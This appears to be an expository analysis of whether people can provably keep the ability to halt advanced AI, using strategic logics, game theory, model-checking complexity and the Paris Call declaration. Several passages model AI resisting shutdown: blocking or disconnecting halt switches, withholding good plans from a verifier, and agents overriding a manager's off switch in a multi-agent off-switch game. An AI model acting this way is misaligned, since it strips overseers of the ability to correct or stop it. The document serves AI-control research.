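The number of possible rule lists grows exponentially with the size limit, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model, Qwen3-32B, propose a natural strategy. A separate program, VITAMIN, then checks whether the strategy works against everything the other agents could do, and only a strategy that passes counts as a success. If it fails, the language model gets a diagnosis and another attempt.

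To test the method, the researchers built a dataset of 4,211 problems, each with a game, a coalition, a goal and a size limit. Five experts wrote the original problems, on subjects such as access control, traffic management and medical operations. The researchers then made variants by renaming things, changing the goals or limits, and adding traps or a disruptive agent.

They report 92% accuracy on 1,411 problems. In 41 of the failures, the language model proposed a strategy that the checker rejected. In the other 72, it proposed none, although one existed under ATL, which doesn't limit a strategy's size. Some of those 72 answers may have been correct, because the only strategies that exist may be over the size limit. The total leaves out 51 problems on which the language model ran out of room for its answer. Counting those as failures lowers accuracy to about 89%.

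The method can solve much larger problems than exhaustive search can. An earlier tool took about 312 seconds for a game with 12 states and a coalition of three, and timed out at 14 states. The new method took about 200 seconds for 50 states and a coalition of 11. On tiny games it is far slower, taking 70 seconds compared with less than one.

A strategy that passes the check is enough for a claim of control, wherever it came from. A failed search proves much less, because a working strategy may never have been proposed. If the language model that proposes plans were the system people wanted to halt, the checker would catch a plan that doesn't work, but it couldn't detect that the model had withheld a good one.

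### Abilities that people may turn out to lack

A modeller may not know which actions an agent will be able to take. In *Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Stochastic Abilities*, Ballot, Malvone and colleagues (2025) deal with this by drawing each agent's set of usable actions at random and then keeping it fixed. Other agents know the odds but can't see which set was drawn. The formula ⟨C⟩^(≥p)φ means that C has a strategy that achieves φ with probability at least p, whatever strategies the others use.

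Their example is an arm-wrestling match. Player 1 is right-handed with probability 0.8 and chooses the arm for the match. With probability 0.75, player 2 is a right-hander who never gives up; with probability 0.15, a left-hander who never gives up; and otherwise a coward. Player 1's best plan is to try intimidation and, if that fails, compete with the stronger arm. The plan fails only against an opponent who has the same strong arm and doesn't give up, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (0.8 × 0.75) − (0.2 × 0.15) = 0.37.

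The two governments can face the same uncertainty. Suppose each has staff for both switches with probability 0.8, for switch 1 only with probability 0.1, and for switch 2 only with probability 0.1. If they can tell each other what staff they have, they can halt the system in one round with probability 0.98, because they fail only when one can use only switch 1 and the other only switch 2. If they can't communicate, the best rule is for each to press switch 1 if it can and switch 2 if not, which works with probability 0.82. Ballot and colleagues define a version of their logic for each case.

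If failed attempts do no harm, the governments can also reach 0.98 without talking, by trying switch 1 in one round and switch 2 in the next. More attempts won't raise that figure. Trying again can help when a switch fails at random, but it doesn't help a government that has nobody trained to use the switch.

The same approach can apply to the AI. If there is a 5% chance that it can block every switch, the ATL formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X halted is false, since the model has to include the blocking move. The probabilistic formula can still be true for p = 0.95. For a new AI system, though, there may be no good basis for estimating the 5%.

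### A halt agreement that each state would rather break

So far everyone has wanted the plan to work. Now suppose that two states, g1 and g2, each run an advanced AI system and decide at the same time whether to halt their own. They do this once, and the outcome lasts. The payoffs, g1's first, are:

| | g2 halts | g2 continues |
|---|---|---|
| g1 halts | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| g1 continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

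Together, the states can ensure that both systems halt, so the ATL formula for a joint halt is true. But each state does better by continuing, whatever the other does. Continuing gets it 4 instead of 3 if the other halts, and 1 instead of 0 if the other continues. If both states reason this way, both continue and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and more communication doesn't solve it, because the states can agree to halt and still continue.

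The only Nash equilibrium is for both to continue. But a Nash equilibrium rules out only gains that one agent could make by changing strategy alone. Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Concurrent Games*, consider what groups could gain by changing strategy together. They say a group has a beneficial deviation if it can switch to a joint strategy that makes every member better off, whatever everyone else then does. An outcome is in the core if no group has a beneficial deviation from it.

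| Outcome | Nash equilibrium? | In the core? | Who has a beneficial deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halt | no | yes | nobody |
| Only g1 halts | no | no | g1 |
| Only g2 halts | no | no | g2 |
| Neither halts | yes | no | both together |

The two tests give opposite results. If neither state halts, both would gain by halting together, so that outcome is not in the core. If both halt, g1 would get 4 by continuing while g2 still halted, but only 1 if g2 responded by continuing too. The core assumes that the others respond in the worst way for the deviator, so g1 has no beneficial deviation.

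That assumption holds only if g2 finds out in time. If g1 can restart its system in secret and g2 learns of it a year later, the core makes the agreement look more stable than it is.

Gutierrez and colleagues also worry that some threats are not credible. For games in which each agent either reaches its goal or doesn't, they define a "strong core" that counts a threat only if everyone who was achieving their goal would still achieve it after carrying out the threat. If that test were applied to these payoffs, g2's threat would fail, because continuing leaves g2 with 1 instead of 3. This seems too strict, because once g1 has broken the agreement, g2 is choosing between 1 and 0, and it would be odd to expect g2 to choose 0.

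### What makes an agreement binding?

Gutierrez and colleagues assume that agents can make binding agreements, without specifying how. In the halt example, a penalty for continuing would make an agreement to halt binding. A state that continues gains 1 compared with halting, whatever the other state does, so any penalty above 1 makes halting the better choice. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to be above 2. The model must also include an agent with the power and the motive to impose the penalty.

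States may be able to keep the agreement without a penalty if they choose again in every round and can see each other's choices. Each can halt for as long as the other does, and continue forever if the other breaks the agreement. A state that breaks it gets 4 once and at most 1 in each later round. If the states care about their average payoff over the long run, as the agents do in Gutierrez and colleagues' games with numerical payoffs, breaking the agreement isn't worth it. But a one-off gain doesn't affect a long-run average. If a single round of unopposed progress gave a state a permanent lead over its rival, retaliation might come too late.

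With three or more states, there may be no stable agreement at all. Gutierrez and colleagues give a game in which three players can stay where they are, for −1 each, or move to one of three better outcomes:

| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Players 1 and 2 can together force R, players 2 and 3 can force B, and players 1 and 3 can force Y. If the plan is R, players 2 and 3 would both gain by forcing B. If it is B, players 1 and 3 would both gain by forcing Y, and if it is Y, players 1 and 2 would both gain by forcing R. So although all three want to leave the starting point, whichever plan they agree on, two of them have a reason to abandon it. Three states that all want a halt could get stuck in the same way over how to share its costs.

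A coalition may also never form, even if it could get its members what they want. In another of Gutierrez and colleagues' examples, player 1 decides whether player 2 or player 3 reaches their goal, and doesn't care which. Players 1 and 3 have a joint strategy that satisfies them both, so the ATL formula for their coalition is true. But the outcome in which player 2 wins is also in the core, because player 3 can't change it alone and player 1 has no reason to help.

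### Losing influence by reasonable steps

People might also give up their power without anyone breaking an agreement. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people steer them, for instance by voting, and partly because these institutions can't run without human work. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can all refuse to cooperate.

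If AI systems do the work better or more cheaply, each employer and each ministry has a good reason to use them, and those that refuse lose to competitors that use them. As governments depend less on their citizens, they have less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their taxpayers. All of this can happen without any AI system plotting or even behaving badly.

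Kulveit and colleagues expect people to struggle to stop the process even if they notice it, because problems in one area spread to others. For example, companies that profit from automation can spend those profits on lobbying. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, those people rely on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in permanent disempowerment and perhaps human extinction, and say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing it.

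A simple model, again with no published source, can illustrate what would happen to the formulas along the way. Ten agencies provide essential services such as food and electricity. In each round, any agency may permanently hand its service to an AI system, which saves the agency money. All ten agencies together can halt the AI at any time. People can get by without it as long as they still run at least six of the services. The proposition "supplied" is true when people have what they need.

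| Claim | No services handed over | Four | Five | All ten, and the AI operates the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can halt the AI: ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X halted | true | true | true | false |
| People can halt it and still get by: ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X(halted ∧ supplied) | true | true | false | false |
| Nothing anyone does can take that ability away: ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(running → ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X(halted ∧ supplied)) | false | false | false | false |

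The first claim becomes false only very late, when the AI operates the switch and could ignore an order to press it. The second becomes false when the fifth agency hands over its service, although that agency did only what the first four had done, and for the same reason. The third is false from the start because nothing prevents five agencies from handing over their services, so it is the only one of the three that people could use as a warning.

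The statement "People can keep using the AI and always be able to halt it and get by" also gives no warning, because it stays true until the fifth service is handed over. Until then, the agencies could all agree to stop at four. They may not do so, for the same reason that the halt agreement is a problem: each agency keeps its own savings, while everyone shares the loss of control.

Smaller coalitions can lose their power before humanity does. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a population can rebel as a last resort, and that soldiers and police can refuse to stop it. If AI systems replace the soldiers and police, "the citizens can remove the government" may become false while "people can remove the government" stays true, because "people" includes the government, which could always resign. Elections may also go on as before, and a majority of parliament can still pass any law it likes,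 even if AI systems draft, interpret and carry out the laws.

### Is an unused power still a power?

A defender of the ATL definition can answer that people who choose not to use a power still have it. A parliament that has followed its advisers for twenty years can still reject their advice. If ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X halted is true, people can still stop the system, and they may keep deciding not to only because they like what it does. Saying that they have lost control because somebody else regrets their choices would confuse control with good judgement.

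This is a good reply where the formula does stay true, and it has some support from sociology. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' account, and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that both accounts include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back. In practice, people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and the expectation of powerful AI might itself set off serious conflict before the AI arrives. On this view, people who have a power they aren't using may soon start to use it.

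But the reply covers only the first row of the table. By the time people want to use their power, they may be able to halt the AI only by cutting off their own food and electricity. They would still have the power to halt it, but not the power to halt it and get by, which is what most people would mean by control. Opposition also has to come early enough. In the model, a protest can prevent this loss after the fourth agency hands over its service but not after the fifth, unless the agencies can take their work back. If they could retrain their staff in a few years, "people can eventually halt the AI and get by" would still be true. Jedlička gives reasons to expect resistance, but none to expect it before a threshold that nobody may be able to see.

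### Who has joined so far?

Some governments have begun to act together on AI safety, though they are still far from a halt agreement. According to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (9 November 2026), no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The call's first commitment is to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks.

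Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, a Turkish news report on the declaration, lists six states among the signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists four civil society organisations and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not on the list.

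*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories promise shutdown mechanisms, but the declaration sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA says it lacks enforcement power. In terms of the halt example, the declaration adds no penalty for continuing, so the payoffs stay much the same.

If all the signatories agreed to halt their most advanced systems, they could presumably do so, since several of the leading developers are among them. They could not ensure that every such system halted, because Google or a Chinese company could keep its own running. "Humanity can halt all of them" might still be true, because that coalition includes the governments and companies that stayed away, which can still sign the declaration. Neither signing nor staying away proves what a government or company would do about a halt.

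## Can a claim of control be checked on a world model?

If a world model is a finite concurrent game structure that lists every state and transition, a computer can decide whether a given ATL formula is true in it. Alur and colleagues' algorithm for this task, called model checking, is based on the operation Pre. For a coalition C and a set of states S, Pre(C, S) contains every state from which C has a joint move that leads into S whatever the other agents do.

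To find the states in which ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted is true, the algorithm works backwards from success:

1. Let S be the set of states in which the system has halted.
2. Compute Pre(H, S) and add its states to S.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

The formula is true in exactly the states that end up in S. The procedure has to stop, because the model has finitely many states and every repetition except the last adds at least one to S.

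### The algorithm on a small model

The original two-switch example has only two states, so the first repetition adds the state "running" and the second adds nothing. A slightly larger version, which has no published source, is more informative. In this version, halting the AI takes two matching presses, one to arm the mechanism and one to trigger it. It also has an early stage in which nobody guards the switches and the AI can disconnect them.

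| State | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Unguarded | disconnected if the AI resists, guarded if it complies |
| Guarded | armed if both governments press the same switch, otherwise guarded |
| Armed | halted if both governments press the same switch, otherwise armed |
| Halted | halted |
| Disconnected | disconnected |

The algorithm starts with "halted" and proceeds as follows:

| Repetition | State added | Reason |
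|---|---|---|
| 1 | armed | if both governments press switch 1, the system halts |
| 2 | guarded | if both governments press switch 1, the mechanism is armed |
| 3 | none | the AI can resist in "unguarded", and nothing leads out of "disconnected" |

So people can ensure a halt from "guarded", "armed" and "halted", but not from the other two states. If a state joins the set in the nth repetition, people need n rounds to ensure a halt from there. If the program records the joint move that let each state join, it can also return a strategy for ensuring a halt.

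For formulas with G, the algorithm removes states instead of adding them. To check ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G ¬disconnected, it starts with every state except "disconnected" and discards any from which people can't force the next state to be in the set. It discards "unguarded" and stops. The algorithm checks nested formulas from the inside out, treating each result as a new proposition.

This model has 5 states with 18 combinations of moves in each, or 90 transitions. Alur and colleagues prove that checking an ATL formula takes time at most proportional to the number of transitions times the formula's length. They reach that bound by splitting each round into two turns, one for the coalition's joint move and one for everyone else's reply, and then solving the resulting turn-based game.

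### What each refinement costs

Earlier sections added compound goals, named strategies, and limits on what people can see, each of which makes checking harder. The table combines results from Alur and colleagues, Mogavero and colleagues, and three further papers: Jamroga and Kurpiewski's *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023); Dima and Ţiplea's *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011); and Berthon, Maubert and Murano's *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (2018). All the complexity results are for the worst case and assume that the model lists every state.

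| Language and strategies | Cost of checking | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ATL | polynomial time (P-complete) | Alur and colleagues |
| ATL* | doubly exponential time (2EXPTIME-complete) | Alur and colleagues |
| Strategy logic, one goal at a time | doubly exponential time (2EXPTIME-complete) | Mogavero and colleagues |
| Strategy logic, unrestricted | non-elementary in the formula, polynomial in the model | Mogavero and colleagues |
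| ATL, uniform strategies without memory | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | Jamroga and Kurpiewski |
| ATL, imperfect information and perfect recall | undecidable | Dima and Ţiplea |
| The same, if the agents' observations form a hierarchy | decidable | Berthon and colleagues |

Doubly exponential time grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about 4 billion for n = 5 and 2 × 10^19 for n = 6. Non-elementary time grows faster than any fixed number of stacked exponentials. In strategy logic, each further switch between "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy" can add another exponential. The claims that people can halt the AI whether they choose first or second have only one goal, so they belong to the fragment that is faster to check. The claim that no government would gain by leaving the plan compares several outcomes and falls outside that fragment.

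These long running times come from the length of the formula, and claims about control tend to be short, so the problem is less serious than it looks. For a fixed formula of ATL* or strategy logic, the running time is polynomial in the size of the model.

When information is limited, the model itself becomes hard to search. In the hidden-switch variant, where the governments don't know which switch works, the algorithm above would add both running states. It checks each state separately, so it can't require the same move in both, as a uniform strategy does. Jamroga and Kurpiewski explain that most tools therefore have to try every possible strategy in the worst case. A government with 3 moves and 20 distinguishable situations has about 3.5 billion memoryless strategies, and two such governments have about 10^19 joint ones.

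The class Δ₂ᴾ contains the problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it got instant answers to questions such as "Is there a uniform strategy that passes this test?" The standard ATL check takes less computation and can refute a claim of control, because a coalition that can't reach a goal even with full information has no uniform strategy for reaching it either. If the check finds a strategy, Jamroga and Kurpiewski's algorithm tries to repair the places where that strategy prescribes different moves in situations that look the same. The algorithm always returns a strategy, but one with conflicts left in it doesn't establish control.

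### Why no algorithm can settle every case

When the members of a coalition have imperfect information but remember everything they have seen, no program can correctly check a claim of control on every model. Alur and colleagues stated this in 2002, based on unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis, and Dima and Ţiplea published a full proof in 2011.

They show how to turn any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, into a game with three agents. Agents 1 and 2 try to avoid an error state forever, and each can observe only one proposition. Agent 3 chooses between branches. At a given moment, each possible history of the game stands for one cell of the machine's tape or for a separator between cells. Neighbouring histories look the same to agent 1 or to agent 2, so that agent must make the same move in both, which carries information from one cell to the next. Any move that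 misrepresents the machine's computation can lead to an error. The two agents can therefore avoid errors forever if and only if the machine never halts. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every machine, whether it halts.

The two governments and their AI already make three agents and a coalition of two, so nobody can build a checker that works for all such models. A program or a person may still settle a claim about those governments for a particular model. Alur and colleagues show that the problem becomes decidable, in exponential time, if each coalition has only one member and the agents take turns. Berthon and colleagues recover decidability for groups whose observations are hierarchical, as in a chain of command where each superior sees everything that those below can see. Two governments that each keep secrets from the other don't fit that pattern.

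### How models grow

Even the fast algorithm is fast only relative to the size of the model. If each of 193 governments can press switch 1, press switch 2 or wait, there are about 10^92 combinations of moves in every state. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby (2008), in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*, prove that when the number of agents can vary, checking ATL on concurrent game structures is no longer polynomial in the usual sense and becomes complete for Δ₃ᴾ, one level above the class for uniform strategies.

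If the agents are interchangeable, the modeller can avoid much of this growth. *Concurrent Game Structures with Roles* (2013) assigns each agent a role and records only how many agents in that role choose each action. With all 193 governments in one role, there are 18,915 possible counts instead of 10^92 combinations. If five of them have vetoes and need their own role, there are 377,055. An earlier paper on the same idea, *No big deal* (2012), points out that the model doesn't grow exponentially with the number of players as long as the number of roles is fixed. *Logic-based Specification and Verification of Homogeneous Dynamic Multi-agent Systems* (2019) also treats the number of identical agents as a parameter. But a role hides any differences in what its members know or control, and those differences often matter when the agents are governments.

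The number of states grows too. Modellers usually describe a system with variables and rules rather than listing its states. A page or two can describe a billion states, so an algorithm that is fast relative to the number of states may be very slow relative to the length of the description.

In *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, He, Mittelmann and colleagues (October 2026) worked out the computational complexity of checking from such a compact description. For ordinary ATL, checking was already known to take exponential time. For uniform strategies without memory, they prove that the problem is complete for P^NEXP, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with an oracle that can decide whether a solution checkable in exponential time exists. This corrects an earlier claim that the problem was complete for the smaller class NEXP. For a strategy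 logic with knowledge operators, also without memory, the complexity rises from polynomial space to alternating exponential time with polynomially many alternations. The checker in effect alternates between guesses and counter-guesses about exponentially large strategies.

He and colleagues also find that it is hard to check whether a group knows how to act, even over a single round. Polynomial space is enough to check whether some joint move would halt the system in the next round, but requiring one joint move to work in every state that some member considers possible makes the problem P^NEXP-complete, as hard as the corresponding question about the long run.

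### What has been checked so far

Two case studies give an idea of what current tools can handle. Both use STV, an experimental model checker for strategic ability.

In the first, Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Sidoruk (2023), in *Towards Modelling and Verification of Social Explainable AI*, model a network of personal AI assistants. Each assistant gathers data, trains a local model and passes it around a ring, and each can accept or reject what it receives. In one version, malicious code has taken over an assistant, which can now lie about the quality of its model. The researchers asked whether this attacker I has a strategy for keeping the quality of the honest assistants' models at or below a level k once sharing is over:

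- φ1 = ⟨⟨I⟩⟩G(shared → every honest assistant's quality ≤ k)
- φ2 = ⟨⟨I⟩⟩G(shared → some honest assistant's quality ≤ k)

| Agents | States | Transitions | Time for φ1 | Time for φ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 886 | 2,007 | under 0.1 s | under 0.1 s |
| 3 | 79,806 | 273,548 | 151 s | 202 s |
| 4 | 6,538,103 | 29,471,247 | 5,061 s | 5,102 s |
| 5 | 93,581,930 | 623,680,431 | 25,828 s | 25,916 s |
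| 6 | over the 8-hour limit | | | |

These runs used a server with 991 GB of memory. φ1 was false and φ2 true every time, so the attacker can hold back at least one honest assistant but can't be sure of holding back all of them. A second version, with an intruder who intercepts models in transit, produced the same results and also ran out of time at six agents. Kurpiewski and colleagues conclude that the design guarantees at least one good model. A false φ1 doesn't establish that guarantee because, as with "the AI cannot prevent a halt", the attacker's lack of a winning strategy doesn't give the honest assistants one.

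The second study, *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues, 2025), models a single agent, the Perun rocket, which carries experiments to the edge of space. At each step the rocket can keep its engine on or turn it off. Kurpiewski and colleagues estimated the effects of each choice from test flights and a simulator, and built models with time steps of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 seconds, which have between 1,102 and 11,210 states. One formula is ⟨⟨Rocket⟩⟩F(GoodState ∧ Finish), where a good state is close to the planned trajectory.

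| Model | Time at 1,102 states | Time at 5,602 states | Time at 11,210 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probabilities | 0.008 s | 0.089 s | 0.119 s |
| Probability at least 0.25 | 4.5 s | 1,022 s | over the 4-hour limit |
| Probability at least 0.25, with imprecise sensors | 6.5 s | 1,801 s | over the 4-hour limit |

Every check that finished returned "true", but the threshold of 0.25 is low. At 0.9, every check of this formula that finished returned "false".

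That is hard to reconcile with the first row, because if the rocket can reach its goal on every possible run, it reaches it with probability 1. Most likely, the model without probabilities lets the rocket choose between outcomes that the other models leave to chance, such as the effects of the weather. The answer can also change with the time step. A second formula requires the rocket to stay in a good state whenever it has disengaged its engine. With full information and a threshold of 0.5, the answer was true for steps of 1 second, false for 0.5, true for 0.2 and false for 0.1. An official who saw only one of those answers could not tell that it depended on the time step.

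Neither study includes a person who makes choices. In the first, adding a fifth agent multiplied the number of states by 14, the smallest increase in the series. At that rate, ten agents would need about 5 × 10^13 states, and many government offices have more than ten people. A tool can check a much smaller model in which each government is one agent, as the 90-transition example shows. But treating a government as one agent assumes that its ministries share what they know and that its officials carry out orders.

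### When the model leaves something out

A model checker's answer, like the guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues hope for, holds relative to a world model. Suppose the modeller of the five-state example doesn't realise that the AI can disconnect unguarded switches, and so leaves out its move "resist". The third repetition then adds "unguarded", and the program wrongly reports that people can ensure a halt from there.

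Leaving out one of the AI's actions can only make ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted wrongly true, because a strategy that works against all the AI's real actions also works against some of them, but a strategy that works against some may fail against the rest. Leaving out an outside agent, such as a company that could restart the system, has the same effect. Leaving out a human action can only make the formula wrongly false, because people can ignore an option they don't need. Adding actions that don't exist reverses these errors, so an extra AI action can make the formula wrongly false and an extra human action can make it wrongly true. A cautious modeller would therefore give the AI every action it might have and give people only the actions they have practised.

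This rule works for ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted but not for every claim. If the governments can disconnect their own switches and the modeller forgets this, the claim that nobody can destroy the ability to halt the system, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted, may be true in the model but false in reality. Omitting one of two switches can also overstate joint ability, because it makes governments with no agreed plan look better coordinated than they are.

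A program that controls a valve has a short list of actions that an engineer can check. An AI agent that can write software and send messages has no such list, since a message might persuade an official to cut a cable. If a cautious model lets every message have every effect, hardly any claim of control will be true. If the model rules out some effects, someone has to justify those limits.

### Assuming how the AI will behave

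One response is to assume something about what the AI will do, rather than consider every possible behaviour. Alur and colleagues do this with fairness constraints, which exclude certain infinite runs. In their railway example, a train can't ensure that it ever enters the gate, because the controller may refuse every request. Under a strong constraint, a controller that has infinitely many chances to grant a request must grant infinitely many, so the train only has to keep asking. Under a weak constraint, if the controller's chance to grant a request never lapses, it must eventually grant one. But each refusal ends that chance, so the controller can still refuse forever.

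The same device changes the result for the jamming variant, where the AI blocks one of two switches in each round. If the AI never permanently stops blocking either switch while it runs, the governments can halt it by pressing switch 1 in every round, because the AI eventually blocks switch 2 instead. ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted is then true, though without any deadline. This result depends entirely on the assumption about how the AI blocks, and an AI that is trying to keep running has good reason to violate it by always blocking switch 1.

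An assumption can also go into the goal, as in the ATL* formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩(assumption → F halted). But any run on which the assumption fails satisfies this goal, so people can make the formula true by breaking the assumption themselves. For example, if the assumption is "the AI is never provoked into resisting", they can satisfy the goal by provoking it into resisting.

A third possibility is to estimate the AI's behaviour from data, as the rocket study does for flight conditions. The study sets the probability of each transition after a given action to the share of recorded cases in which that transition followed the action. Unlike the weather, which doesn't respond to a rocket's plan, an AI may behave differently when people start trying to switch it off, and records of ordinary operation contain few such attempts.

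### Systems that defer alone but not together

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows how two AI systems that each wait for human approval when tested alone may not both wait when they run side by side.

In their example, two AI agents, A1 and A2, each manage an advertising campaign for one firm. Each can launch its campaign and override the manager's off switch, wait for the manager to decide, or scrap the campaign. If only one campaign runs, the firm earns its value, u1 or u2. If both run, they share a budget and the firm earns 0.4u1 + 0.6u2. Everyone wants the firm to do well, but each agent is optimistic about its own campaign, with an expected value of 0.48, and pessimistic about the other's, at −0.48. The manager knows the true values but sometimes makes mistakes. These are the payoffs that the agents expect, A1's first:

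| | A2 launches | A2 waits | A2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| A1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| A1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Testing either agent alone amounts to assuming that the other has scrapped its campaign. Each agent then prefers to wait, by 0.49 to 0.48. If A2 is waiting, however, A1 prefers to launch, by 0.41 to 0.39, and once A1 launches, A2 prefers to launch too. The only Nash equilibrium in which neither agent randomises is for both to launch, though by their own estimates both would be better off if both waited. An agent that waits risks letting the manager run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to do badly.

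Agrawal and colleagues prove that deference carries over from individuals to the group if the payoffs simply add up. The other agent's campaign then adds the same amount to each of an agent's options, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. A small departure from additive payoffs is enough to break this. With the example's uncertainty and rate of human error, an agent on its own waits if it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. An agent that expects 0.4 therefore waits, but if running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, it launches when the other agent does, because its own contribution is now worth 0.55.

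The model covers only two agents, which choose once and simultaneously, can't communicate, and answer to one manager. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that letting the agents take turns or exchange messages might help or might make things worse. If the agents know the true values and the manager never errs, waiting is always at least as good as the alternatives, however the payoffs combine.

A model checker's result can be misleading if the modeller draws the wrong conclusion from tests of the agents. In the full game, the manager has no strategy that ensures that neither campaign runs, because either agent can launch without asking. If the modeller deletes both "launch" moves because each agent waited when tested alone, the formula for the manager's control becomes true, but the model no longer matches how the two agents will act together. Only tests of the two agents together could justify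 deleting those moves.
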